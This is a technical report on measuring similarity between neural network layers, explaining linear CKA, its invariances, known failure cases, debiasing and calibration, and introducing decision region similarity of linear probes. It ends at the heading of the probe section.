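# Comparing neural network layers by probe decision regions and by centered kernel alignment

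## Layers, linear probes and the question of similarity

In a neural network that classifies images, the first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer gives a score for each class. The numbers in between are called activations, one per neuron. Researchers compare activations to find out, for example, whether two networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar internals, or when in training a layer stops changing. To do this, they need a way to measure how similar two sets of activations are, and there is no single obvious choice.

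This report covers two such rules. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks. CKA compares the geometric arrangement of the same inputs in the two sets of activations. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) proposed decision region similarity (DRS). DRS is the share of sampled inputs on which two simple classifiers, one for each set of activations, give the same label.

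### The representation matrix

For each input, a layer with $p$ neurons produces a vector of $p$ activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. Stacking the vectors for $n$ inputs gives an $n \times p$ matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Convolutional layers produce grids of activations, and researchers usually flatten each grid into a vector before stacking. A second layer, or the same layer at a later point in training, gives a second matrix $Y$ for the same inputs.

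Matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same image, but their columns generally do not correspond. If the two layers differ in width, $X - Y$ is undefined. If the widths match, the difference can be computed but means very little, because nothing ties the seventh neuron of one network to the seventh neuron of another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes in its count of redundant parameter settings that a layer of $d$ neurons allows $d!$ such relabellings, so a layer of ten allows 3,628,800.

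Scale is arbitrary too, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 5 and its outgoing weights are divided by 5, its column in $X$ becomes five times as large but the network's output stays the same. This works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, which does not hold for curved activations such as the sigmoid. Such a change is called a parameter symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines this, in its strictest form, as a transformation $g$ of the parameters $\theta$ with $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for every input $x$.

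Suppose the next layer begins by multiplying the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. Replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, leaves the product unchanged. The next layer can therefore work equally well from activations that have been rotated, stretched or sheared. In a network without nonlinearities, the weights can produce all of these changes. A ReLU layer cannot, because it never outputs a negative number and most rotations would require some. For ReLU layers, the equivalence concerns what a following layer could compute from the activations, not which activations training could produce.

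The problem is milder when comparing one layer at two points in training, since neuron 7 at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) is the same unit as neuron 7 at epoch 1,000, with different weights. But a pattern that neuron 7 responded to early on may later be spread across several other neurons, and an entry-by-entry comparison would show this as a large change.

### Linear probes and decision regions

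One way around the mismatch of columns is to turn each representation into something whose columns do have a fixed meaning: scores for named classes. The tool for this is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the representations of a frozen layer, separately from the network. For a representation $h$ the probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ one offset per class. Class $j$ gets the raw score $s_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one, $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the number for the correct class large, while the network's own weights stay as they are. The probe's label is the class with the largest score, the argmax. Softmax preserves the order of the raw scores, so the label depends only on which $s_j$ is biggest.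 More generally, a readout is the output of any linear function that someone fits on a representation, whether a score or a label, and the values it is fitted to predict are its target.

Before probes were used to compare layers, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to measure how suitable each layer's activations were for classification. They suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the network. A layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio argued that later layers contribute by putting the information into a more convenient format. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as a page of hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly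 recognize the danger only from the photograph. A linear classifier can use class information only if it is in a simple form, so the classifier's error on a layer's activations indicates how far the information there has reached that form.

For that purpose, a single number per layer was enough, either the probe's loss or its error rate. But error rates are a crude way to compare two layers, because two probes that each label 80 per cent of inputs correctly may agree on every input or, if they err on different inputs, disagree on 40 per cent of them. Comparing the probes themselves requires keeping their individual labels.

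This is where decision regions come in. A decision region is the set of inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. Picture all possible inputs as points on a sheet of paper (real images would need thousands of dimensions) and a probe with two classes, cat and dog. Colour every point blue where the probe's label is cat and orange where it is dog. The blue area is one decision region and the orange area is the other. In the space of activations the border between them is straight, because the label is cat exactly where

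$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})\cdot h + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}}) > 0.$$

A linear probe's decision boundary is straight in the space of activations $h$, but it need not be straight when plotted over the inputs. The layers below the probe map the inputs to $h$ nonlinearly, so the plotted boundary can be a curve or enclose several separate regions of one class within the other.

A linear probe on a second layer divides the same input space into a second set of decision regions. Comparing the two sets doesn't depend on the layers' widths or the order of their neurons. DRS uses sampled inputs to estimate the share of the input space where the two probes predict the same class.

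### Invariance

The other way to handle the mismatch is to keep the activations and choose a similarity score that doesn't change when the columns of either representation are shuffled or rotated. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), defines a measure $m$ of the similarity between representations $X$ and $Y$ as invariant to a group of transformations if $m(X, Y) = m(\varphi(X), \varphi'(Y))$ for all $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ in that group.

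A layer with two neurons and three inputs illustrates this. The table gives its activations in their original form, after a 90-degree rotation, and after a stretch that multiplies the second neuron's activations by ten.

| Input | Original | Rotated by 90° | Second neuron × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 10) |
| C | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 10) |

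The rotation changes every entry of the matrix but none of the distances between inputs: A and B are $\sqrt{5}$ apart before and after, A and C are 1 apart, and B and C are 2 apart. It also preserves the inner products (0, 4 and 1 for the same pairs), so any score that uses only distances or inner products is invariant to rotation. A linear probe can still classify the inputs the same way. On the original activations, a two-class probe with weights $(1, -1)$ and no offset gives A, B and C the scores 2, −1 and 1, which puts A and C in one class and B in the other. On the rotated activations, the weights $(1, 1)$ give the same scores.

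The stretch is another matter. C used to lie nearer to A than to B. Now its distance to A is 10 and its distance to B is still 2, so its nearest neighbour has changed. Yet the weights $(1, -0.1)$ again give 2, −1 and 1. The arrangement of the inputs is different, and every labelling that a linear probe could produce before the stretch is still available after it. (Whether training would actually arrive at those weights is a separate question, and not a minor one.)

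Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity score should be invariant to rotation, reflection, permutation and uniform scaling of the whole representation, but not to stretching it by different amounts in different directions. Other researchers have argued that a score should ignore such stretching too, because a following layer can always undo it. Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons against this. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no row of $X$ is a linear combination of the others, then some invertible matrix maps $X$ to any other matrix of that size with the same property. A score that ignores all invertible linear changes must therefore rate all these representations as equally similar to any third one, so it cannot distinguish between them. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent converges first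 along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a representation unequally affects how a model learns from it.

Treating representations as the same when they differ only by a rotation is a judgement about what should count as a difference, and it can fail in particular cases. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors whose axes have meanings, such as one running from "bright" to "dark". After a rotation, the axes may no longer have those meanings.

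### Two meanings of "similar"

The stretched layer is similar to the original in one sense and dissimilar in another. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Two representations are similar if they place the same pairs of inputs close together and the same pairs far apart. Two models are functionally similar if they behave alike on a task. Comparing outputs requires no invariances, because each output column stands for the same class in both models. A measure that ignored the order of the columns would treat a model that is certain of "cat" and a model that is certain of "dog" as equivalent. A middle layer has no class outputs, but a probe supplies them, which makes a functional comparison possible anywhere in the network.

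"The same usable output" can mean more than one thing. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither holds usable information about the target that the other lacks. "Usable" is relative to a family of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, so two layers may differ under linear predictors but be similar under more flexible ones. DRS instead tests whether two particular fitted probes give the same label to the same input. Two layers could be equally informative about the classes on ordinary photographs while their probes disagree on inputs unlike any training image, where the training labels don't directly constrain the probes.

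It also matters whether the outputs being compared come from the probe or from the network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. Linear decodability is a common test of whether information is in a usable format, but on its own it is no evidence that the system uses that information, because a probe may pick up a pattern in a layer that the rest of the network never uses.

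In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analysed how function-preserving changes to the weights alter the hidden activations of networks with one hidden layer. They reduced these changes to adding, duplicating and scaling features. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the network's output the same, but that neuron's column now counts twice in every inner product between inputs. A probe gains no new readout from the copy. Adding a neuron with new incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero also changes the geometry but not the output, but here a probe on the layer may be able to use the new neuron to label some inputs differently. The geometry of a layer, the labels a probe can read from it and the function the whole network computes are therefore distinct,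 and one can change while another stays fixed.

Linear networks show most clearly how much hidden geometry can vary without changing the function a network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. Inserting an invertible matrix $Q$ turns the weights into $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, which transforms the hidden representation by $Q$ but leaves $\hat{y}$ unchanged. Such networks also have freedom in directions irrelevant to the task. Using this freedom as well, Braun and colleagues chose weights that perfectly solve a classification of items in a hierarchy while the items' hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant. Conversely, networks with identical hidden representations can compute different functions if their output weights differ. Both examples show what is possible, but how often ordinary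 training produces such cases is an empirical question.

Klabunde and colleagues warn that measures of how similar two networks' outputs are will not generally correlate with measures of how similar their representations are. They allow that if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, do not show that the representations in earlier layers are similar.

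Sharon and Dar applied both CKA and DRS to the same layers at many points in the same training runs. This raises the question, central to what follows, of when a comparison of geometry and a comparison of probe labels agree. They may disagree because training has stretched a layer, as in the third column of the table, without changing which readouts are available. The disagreement may also come from the measurement. Sharon and Dar note that probe training involves some randomness, so two probes on the same representation need not agree everywhere. The choice of inputs on which to compare labels, the way of scoring agreement and the number of inputs behind a CKA value can also each change a score even if the network stays the same.

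## Centered kernel alignment and how it is estimated

CKA compares two activation matrices whose rows correspond to the same images. For each layer, it tabulates the similarity between every pair of images, then measures how closely the two tables agree.

### Computing linear CKA

The Gram matrix of a representation $X$ is $K = XX^\top$, whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. For $n$ inputs, $K$ is $n \times n$ whatever the width of the layer, so the Gram matrix $L = YY^\top$ of a second layer has the same shape.

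Both tables first need centering, by subtracting from each column of $X$ and $Y$ its mean over the inputs. Without centering, two layers whose neurons all have large constant offsets would look alike however differently they treated the images, because the offsets would make all the inner products large. Centering the columns of $X$ changes the Gram matrix from $K$ to $HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the means.

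Multiplying the matching entries of the two centered matrices and adding up the products gives $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$. Dividing this by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, so CKA divides that out:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)^{1/2}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)^{1/2}}.$$

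This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices when each is written as a vector of $n^2$ numbers, as *SOTAlign* (2026) shows. It lies between 0 and 1. When the kernel is the inner product, the ratio is called linear CKA, which Sharon and Dar use. Kornblith and colleagues note that statisticians have known linear CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient.

Centered kernel alignment can be calculated by hand for the three inputs in the earlier table. Their original activations were (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), with column means 4/3 and 2/3. Subtracting the means leaves (2/3, −2/3), (−4/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and the inner products of these vectors are the entries of $\bar K$ below. Multiplying the second neuron's original activations by ten and repeating these steps gives $\bar L$.

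$$\bar K = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -10 & 2\\ -10 & 17 & -7\\ 2 & -7 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar L = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 404 & -208 & -196\\ -208 & 116 & 92\\ -196 & 92 & 104\end{pmatrix}$$

The factors of 1/9 cancel, so they can be left out. The products of matching entries add up to 7,812, the squared entries of $\bar K$ to 684 and those of $\bar L$ to 367,776. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{7812}{\sqrt{684 \times 367776}} \approx 0.49.$$

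Most of the drop in CKA comes from a few pairs of inputs. For A and C, the entry in $\bar K$ is slightly positive because the first neuron responds to both equally, but the entry in $\bar L$ is strongly negative because the enlarged second neuron separates them. Rotating the activations leaves $\bar K$ unchanged, so the CKA is 1. A linear probe can produce the same labels from all three versions of the activations, so probes could agree perfectly even when the CKA is 0.49.

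For centered $X$ and $Y$ the score has a second form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $Y^\top X$ holds the inner product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, so the similarity between tables of images is also a summary of how the neurons of the two layers vary together. The second form saves memory when there are more images than neurons, because the numerator needs only a table of neurons by neurons.

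### Invariances and related measures

To rotate a representation is to multiply it by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, and

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

An orthogonal transformation of the activations leaves the Gram matrix, and therefore the score, unchanged. Reflections and reorderings of the neurons are special cases. Multiplying all activations by a number $a$ multiplies the Gram matrix by $a^2$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator of the score. A general invertible matrix $A$ turns the Gram matrix into $XAA^\top X^\top$, which changes the relative weight of different directions unless $AA^\top$ is a multiple of the identity. In the worked example, $AA^\top$ had 1 and 100 on its diagonal.

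It is not obvious that a measure should ignore $A$ as well. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalization, a standard operation that shifts and rescales each neuron. Batch normalization applies an invertible linear map, yet it changes how a network behaves.

The argument about dimensions from Kornblith and colleagues is more decisive, and its proof is short. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Adding $p - n$ suitable rows to each makes them square and invertible. Call the enlarged matrices $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$, and set $A = \hat X^{-1}\hat Y$. Then $\hat X A = \hat Y$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation read $XA = Y$. A measure $s$ that ignores every invertible $A$ must therefore satisfy

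$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation $Z$. The condition that neurons match or outnumber inputs is easy to meet. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on 32 × 32 images has 65,536 activations, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the best-known measure with this property. It finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose values over the inputs correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. CCA gives 1 for the original and stretched activations above. However, with three inputs it would give 1 for any two layers that each have two independent neurons, because centering leaves only two free dimensions and the two neurons fill them.

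Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that brings one cloud of points closest to the other. The distance that remains is the Procrustes distance. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this analysis to language models. CKA can also use a kernel other than the inner product, most often the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends on the distance between two inputs. In the table, $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of $X$ and $Y$, and $p_1$ is the smaller of the two widths.

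| Measure | What it computes | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Cosine between the centered Gram matrices | Rotation, uniform scaling |
| RBF CKA | The same cosine, with $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ in place of the inner product | Rotation; uniform scaling if $\sigma$ is a fixed fraction of the median distance |
| CCA (mean squared) | $\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2 / p_1$ | Any invertible linear map |
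| Procrustes distance (squared) | $\min_{O^\top O = I}\lVert XO - Y\rVert_F^2$ | Rotation; uniform scaling if both matrices are first given the same norm |

Kornblith and colleagues tested several similarity measures on a task with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random weights, then used each measure to find the layer in one copy most similar to a given layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression from one layer to the other and 15.1 per cent for the best variant of CCA, which discards low-variance directions first. The gap was much smaller for transformers whose layers all had the same width. Every measure did reasonably well on these, with RBF CKA and mean squared CCA slightly better than the rest.

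The RBF kernel did as well as the linear one when its bandwidth $\sigma$ was 0.4 or 0.8 of the median distance, but fell to 80.6 per cent at 0.2, where only very close pairs of inputs count. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) similarly found that linear CKA results correlated strongly with RBF CKA results at $\sigma = 0.4$ but much less at 0.2. RBF scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the bandwidth is reported.

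### The weight of large directions

A principal component is a direction along which activations vary, chosen so that the first has the greatest variance, the second the greatest of what is left, and so on. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of these components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

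Here $u_X^i$ is the normalised pattern of values that component $i$ takes over the inputs, and $\lambda_X^i$ is proportional to the component's variance. Each pair of components contributes the squared overlap of their patterns, multiplied by both variances. Mean squared CCA sums the same squared overlaps without the $\lambda$ factors.

Suppose two layers share one component of variance 100, and each has 50 further components of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. These unrelated components make up a third of each layer's variance, but CKA is still 0.995, because the numerator is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the denominator is $10{,}000 + 50$. As the first component's share of the variance in each layer approaches 100 per cent, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two first components.

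One argument for giving large components more weight is that networks trained from different starting weights agree mainly on those components, as Kornblith and colleagues found. In the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. But small components can also matter to a probe. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Ding and co-workers in which removing low-variance components made probes significantly less accurate but hardly changed CKA. One remedy is to report the share of variance in the first few components next to the score. Another is to use a regularised form of CCA, which can be varied continuously from CCA to linear CKA, to check whether a conclusion holds under a flatter weighting.

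### Known failures and their remedies

A handful of images can produce a dominant component. Heatmaps of CKA between all the layers of a very deep or wide network often contain a bright square, where a long run of consecutive layers all have high CKA with one another. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to small groups of images with similar backgrounds. Inside the block, these images had projections on the first component orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Plain blue images activated the layers of the first network even more strongly, but plain white images did not.

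Nguyen and colleagues examined three runs of a 164-layer network, and the block disappeared in all three when they left the most dominant 10 per cent of images out of the comparison. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. Anyone who finds a block can run the same check by recomputing CKA without the images that have the largest activations. RBF and cosine kernels made the blocks fainter but did not remove them. Varying the colours of the training images also made them weaker.

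The CKA values reflect real large activations, but they don't show that most images have similar representations throughout the block. Comparisons over training can mislead in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues found that blocks appear early, but that the representations and the dominant images inside them keep changing substantially, so a heatmap may look stable long before the representations stop changing.

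Davari and colleagues derived a general result of this kind. Take a centered representation $X$, keep a share $\rho$ of the inputs, the subset $S$, where they are, and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between $X$ and the altered copy tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(X) = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

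$\mathrm{PR}$, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the representation effectively occupies. The limit arises because CKA weights directions by their variance. When $c$ is large, the split between moved and unmoved inputs accounts for nearly all of the copy's variance, so CKA depends on how much of the variance in $X$ lies along that split. If only one input out of many thousands moves, almost none of the variance in $X$ lies along it.

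If points move parallel to a classifier's boundaries, the same classifier works on both the original and moved versions with the same margins. Davari and colleagues tested this on the representations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 network. A linear classifier separated the classes with about 91 per cent accuracy. When they moved one class without crossing a boundary, CKA fell quickly towards 0, but a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of both versions correctly. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to be moved very far.

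How low the score falls depends on the layer. If a network collapsed each of its ten classes to a single point, with the points equally spaced, the formula would give a limit of 1/3 as one class moves away. Examples within a real class are spread out, which lowers the limit.

Changing the kernel does not reliably help. On two artificial clusters of 10,000 points each, moving one cluster lowered both linear CKA and most versions of RBF CKA to below 0.2. Only the version with $\sigma$ set to 0.2 times the median distance was unaffected, and that bandwidth did worst at matching layers.

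Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce CKA values they chose, with a penalty for departing from its original outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 per cent after they raised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4 per cent after they lowered it. They could make the CKA heatmap look like a Christmas tree or a carrot with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In the network with raised similarity, training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else, although the objective did not require this.

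These examples are constructed, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes may not arise in many applications. They urge particular caution with networks whose training history is unknown, and recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance. For researchers who want a score unaffected by such moves, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes a similarity based on latent functional maps. In its tests, this score identified corresponding layers, as CKA does, and stayed high under perturbations that left the classes linearly separable. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question, since someone studying geometry would presumably want to know that a class had moved far from the others.

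Duplicated neurons are a simpler way to change the geometry while a network's function stays the same. Theiss and colleagues had analysed this for Gram matrices, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, extend the analysis to linear CKA. They prove that copies and unequal scaling can dominate the comparison between two networks that compute the same function. A case with two features shows how far this can go. Let $u$ and $v$ be two centered, uncorrelated features of equal variance, normalised to length 1. One network has $k$ copies of $u$ and one of $v$, the other has one of $u$ and $k$ of $v$, and each divides the outgoing weights among the copies so that its output does not change. The Gram matrices are $k\,uu^\top + vv^\top$ and $uu^\top + k\,vv^\top$, and therefore

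$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2k}{k^2+1}.$$

The score is 1 with one copy of each, 0.20 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. In every case, a linear probe has exactly the same readouts available in both networks. Yamins and Nayebi propose converting each representation to a standard form before comparing, so that repeated features count once and have balanced scales. This loses some of the sensitivity to scale that Kornblith and colleagues wanted to keep.

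CKA can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) scrambled the weights of two ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections) with random noise and found a CKA of 0.99 between their first layers. The CKA between a network pretrained on a large image collection and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was only 0.95. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA among the early layers of a normally trained network, one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one, though linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

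Cui and colleagues correct for this by regression. With $K_0$ for the Gram matrix of the raw pixels, they replace each layer's Gram matrix by

$$K - \hat\alpha K_0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the least-squares coefficient, remove any negative eigenvalues that result, and compute CKA on what remains. The scrambled pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. That illustration used only 20 images, few enough for sampling error to matter. But in a larger test on the CIFAR-10 test set, the correction doubled the share of related network pairs that stood out from random ones, from 0.24 to 0.5 on average over the blocks of the network. In the deeper blocks neither version could tell them apart.

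The corrected score has the same invariances as CKA, but it compares only what each layer adds to the arrangement of the pixels, under the assumption that the pixels' contribution is linear and additive. Two layers that both preserve that arrangement do have similar geometry, and CKA includes this similarity.

Even with these corrections, CKA would not measure how the rest of the network uses a layer. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this with pairs of tasks that have identical representations, and so a CKA of 1, but whose output layers have zero alignment under the measure it studies. Chan and colleagues use CKA only to describe overall geometry. They warn against using it as a proxy for linear separability or for equivalence on a task, even though it can be read as an average over linear readouts.

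### Estimating CKA from a sample of inputs

All the scores so far treat the sampled inputs as the whole population. With few inputs and many neurons, the usual formula gives values that are too high, even when the two layers have nothing in common.

Consider two layers of independent random noise, each with $d$ neurons of variance 1. The inner product of an input with itself is about $d$ in both layers, and the inner product of two different inputs scatters around zero with variance $d$. The $n$ entries on the diagonals of the two Gram matrices therefore contribute about $nd^2$ to the numerator of CKA, although no relation exists between the layers. The denominator is about $nd^2 + n^2d$, which gives

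$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Layers of pure noise score about 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many. When neurons are correlated, as in real layers, the participation ratio replaces $d$, so the bias is usually smaller than it would be for the same number of uncorrelated neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the expected score for unrelated layers grows in proportion to $d/n$ to leading order, and confirms the effect in simulations with several kinds of noise.

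Because the error comes from the diagonals, the standard correction removes them. Song and colleagues' unbiased estimator of HSIC sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and adjusts the centering to match:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right].$$

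$\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ needs at least four inputs, so the worked example is too small for it. Using $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula gives the debiased score. This score is a ratio of unbiased estimates, but is not itself exactly unbiased, and it can be slightly negative for unrelated layers.

The same estimator can be computed in small batches. A Gram matrix for 10,000 images has 100 million entries, and a wide convolutional layer's activations for all the images may not fit in memory. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ on batches of 256 test images, averaged the numerator and the two denominator terms of CKA separately over the batches, and then divided. They went through the test set ten times to stabilize the estimate. Their estimator converges to the same value regardless of batch size.

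Averaging the ordinary HSIC over batches would not work this way, because each batch has the bias of a small sample. For noise with 1,000 effective directions, the formula above gives 0.80 at a batch size of 256 and 0.09 for all 10,000 images together. Using more batches would reduce the variance of the average but not its bias.

For convolutional layers, one must also choose whether to flatten the grid or average each channel over all positions, which is usually called pooling. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid gives 65,536 columns if flattened and 64 if pooled. With flattened activations, two images count as similar only if the same features occur in the same places. Pooling discards the positions, so the same object in a different corner can still give a similar vector. It also reduces the number of neurons relative to inputs, and with it the potential for bias. The two versions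 measure different things, and neither is a correction of the other. However, a study that compares CKA with a probe should use the same version for both, since a probe on pooled activations cannot use positional information.

### Calibration against chance

An alternative to correcting the formula is to measure how high the score goes by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each image's activations in one layer are paired with those of a random image in the other, and recompute the similarity. They do this 200 times. With the real score $s$ included there are 201 values, and the 191st from the bottom becomes the threshold $\tau$ at the 5 per cent level. The calibrated score is

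$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.85, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.33 and a perfect score remains 1. For CKA, the results closely match those of the debiased formula, but shuffling also works for measures that have no such formula. Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, it has to take the groups into account.

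Shuffling can also correct for the bias from reporting only the highest of many values, which no correction to HSIC can do. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the maximum. The more pairs they compare, the higher the maximum will be by chance. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum was systematically higher for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two, and calibrating each pair separately did not remove the effect. The remedy is to shuffle the images repeatedly, using the same order for every layer of one network each time, and use the distribution of the resulting maxima as the baseline.

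The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, was the claim that changed most. It holds that networks' representations converge as the networks grow, even between those trained on images and those trained on text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of models, with widths from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Raw linear CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

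Gröger and colleagues conclude that large models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that the models agree on the overall geometry. They describe this as an absence of calibrated evidence, which is a weaker claim than that the geometries do not converge.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) questions how much can be concluded from the contrast between the two measures. If two representations rank all pairs of inputs in the same order by distance, but one stretches long distances more than short ones, they have exactly the same neighbours and yet a CKA below 1. For small deviations, the paper splits the gap between CKA and 1 into a part due to this stretching and a part due to real disagreement about distances. A low CKA with a high neighbour score may reflect only the stretching. The contrast between the trends may also depend on the choice to calibrate a maximum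 over layers.

When a single layer is compared at two points in training, few would doubt that the score is above chance, and there is no maximum over layers to correct for. Calibration still matters if the layer's effective number of directions changes during training, because the baseline changes with it. Calibration does not remove the effect of the images. Shuffling breaks the link between the two layers' inputs, so any similarity between two random networks that arises because they receive the same images still counts as real under this test. Removing this similarity requires the regression on pixel similarity or a comparison with an untrained network on the same images.

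## Decision region similarity of linear probes

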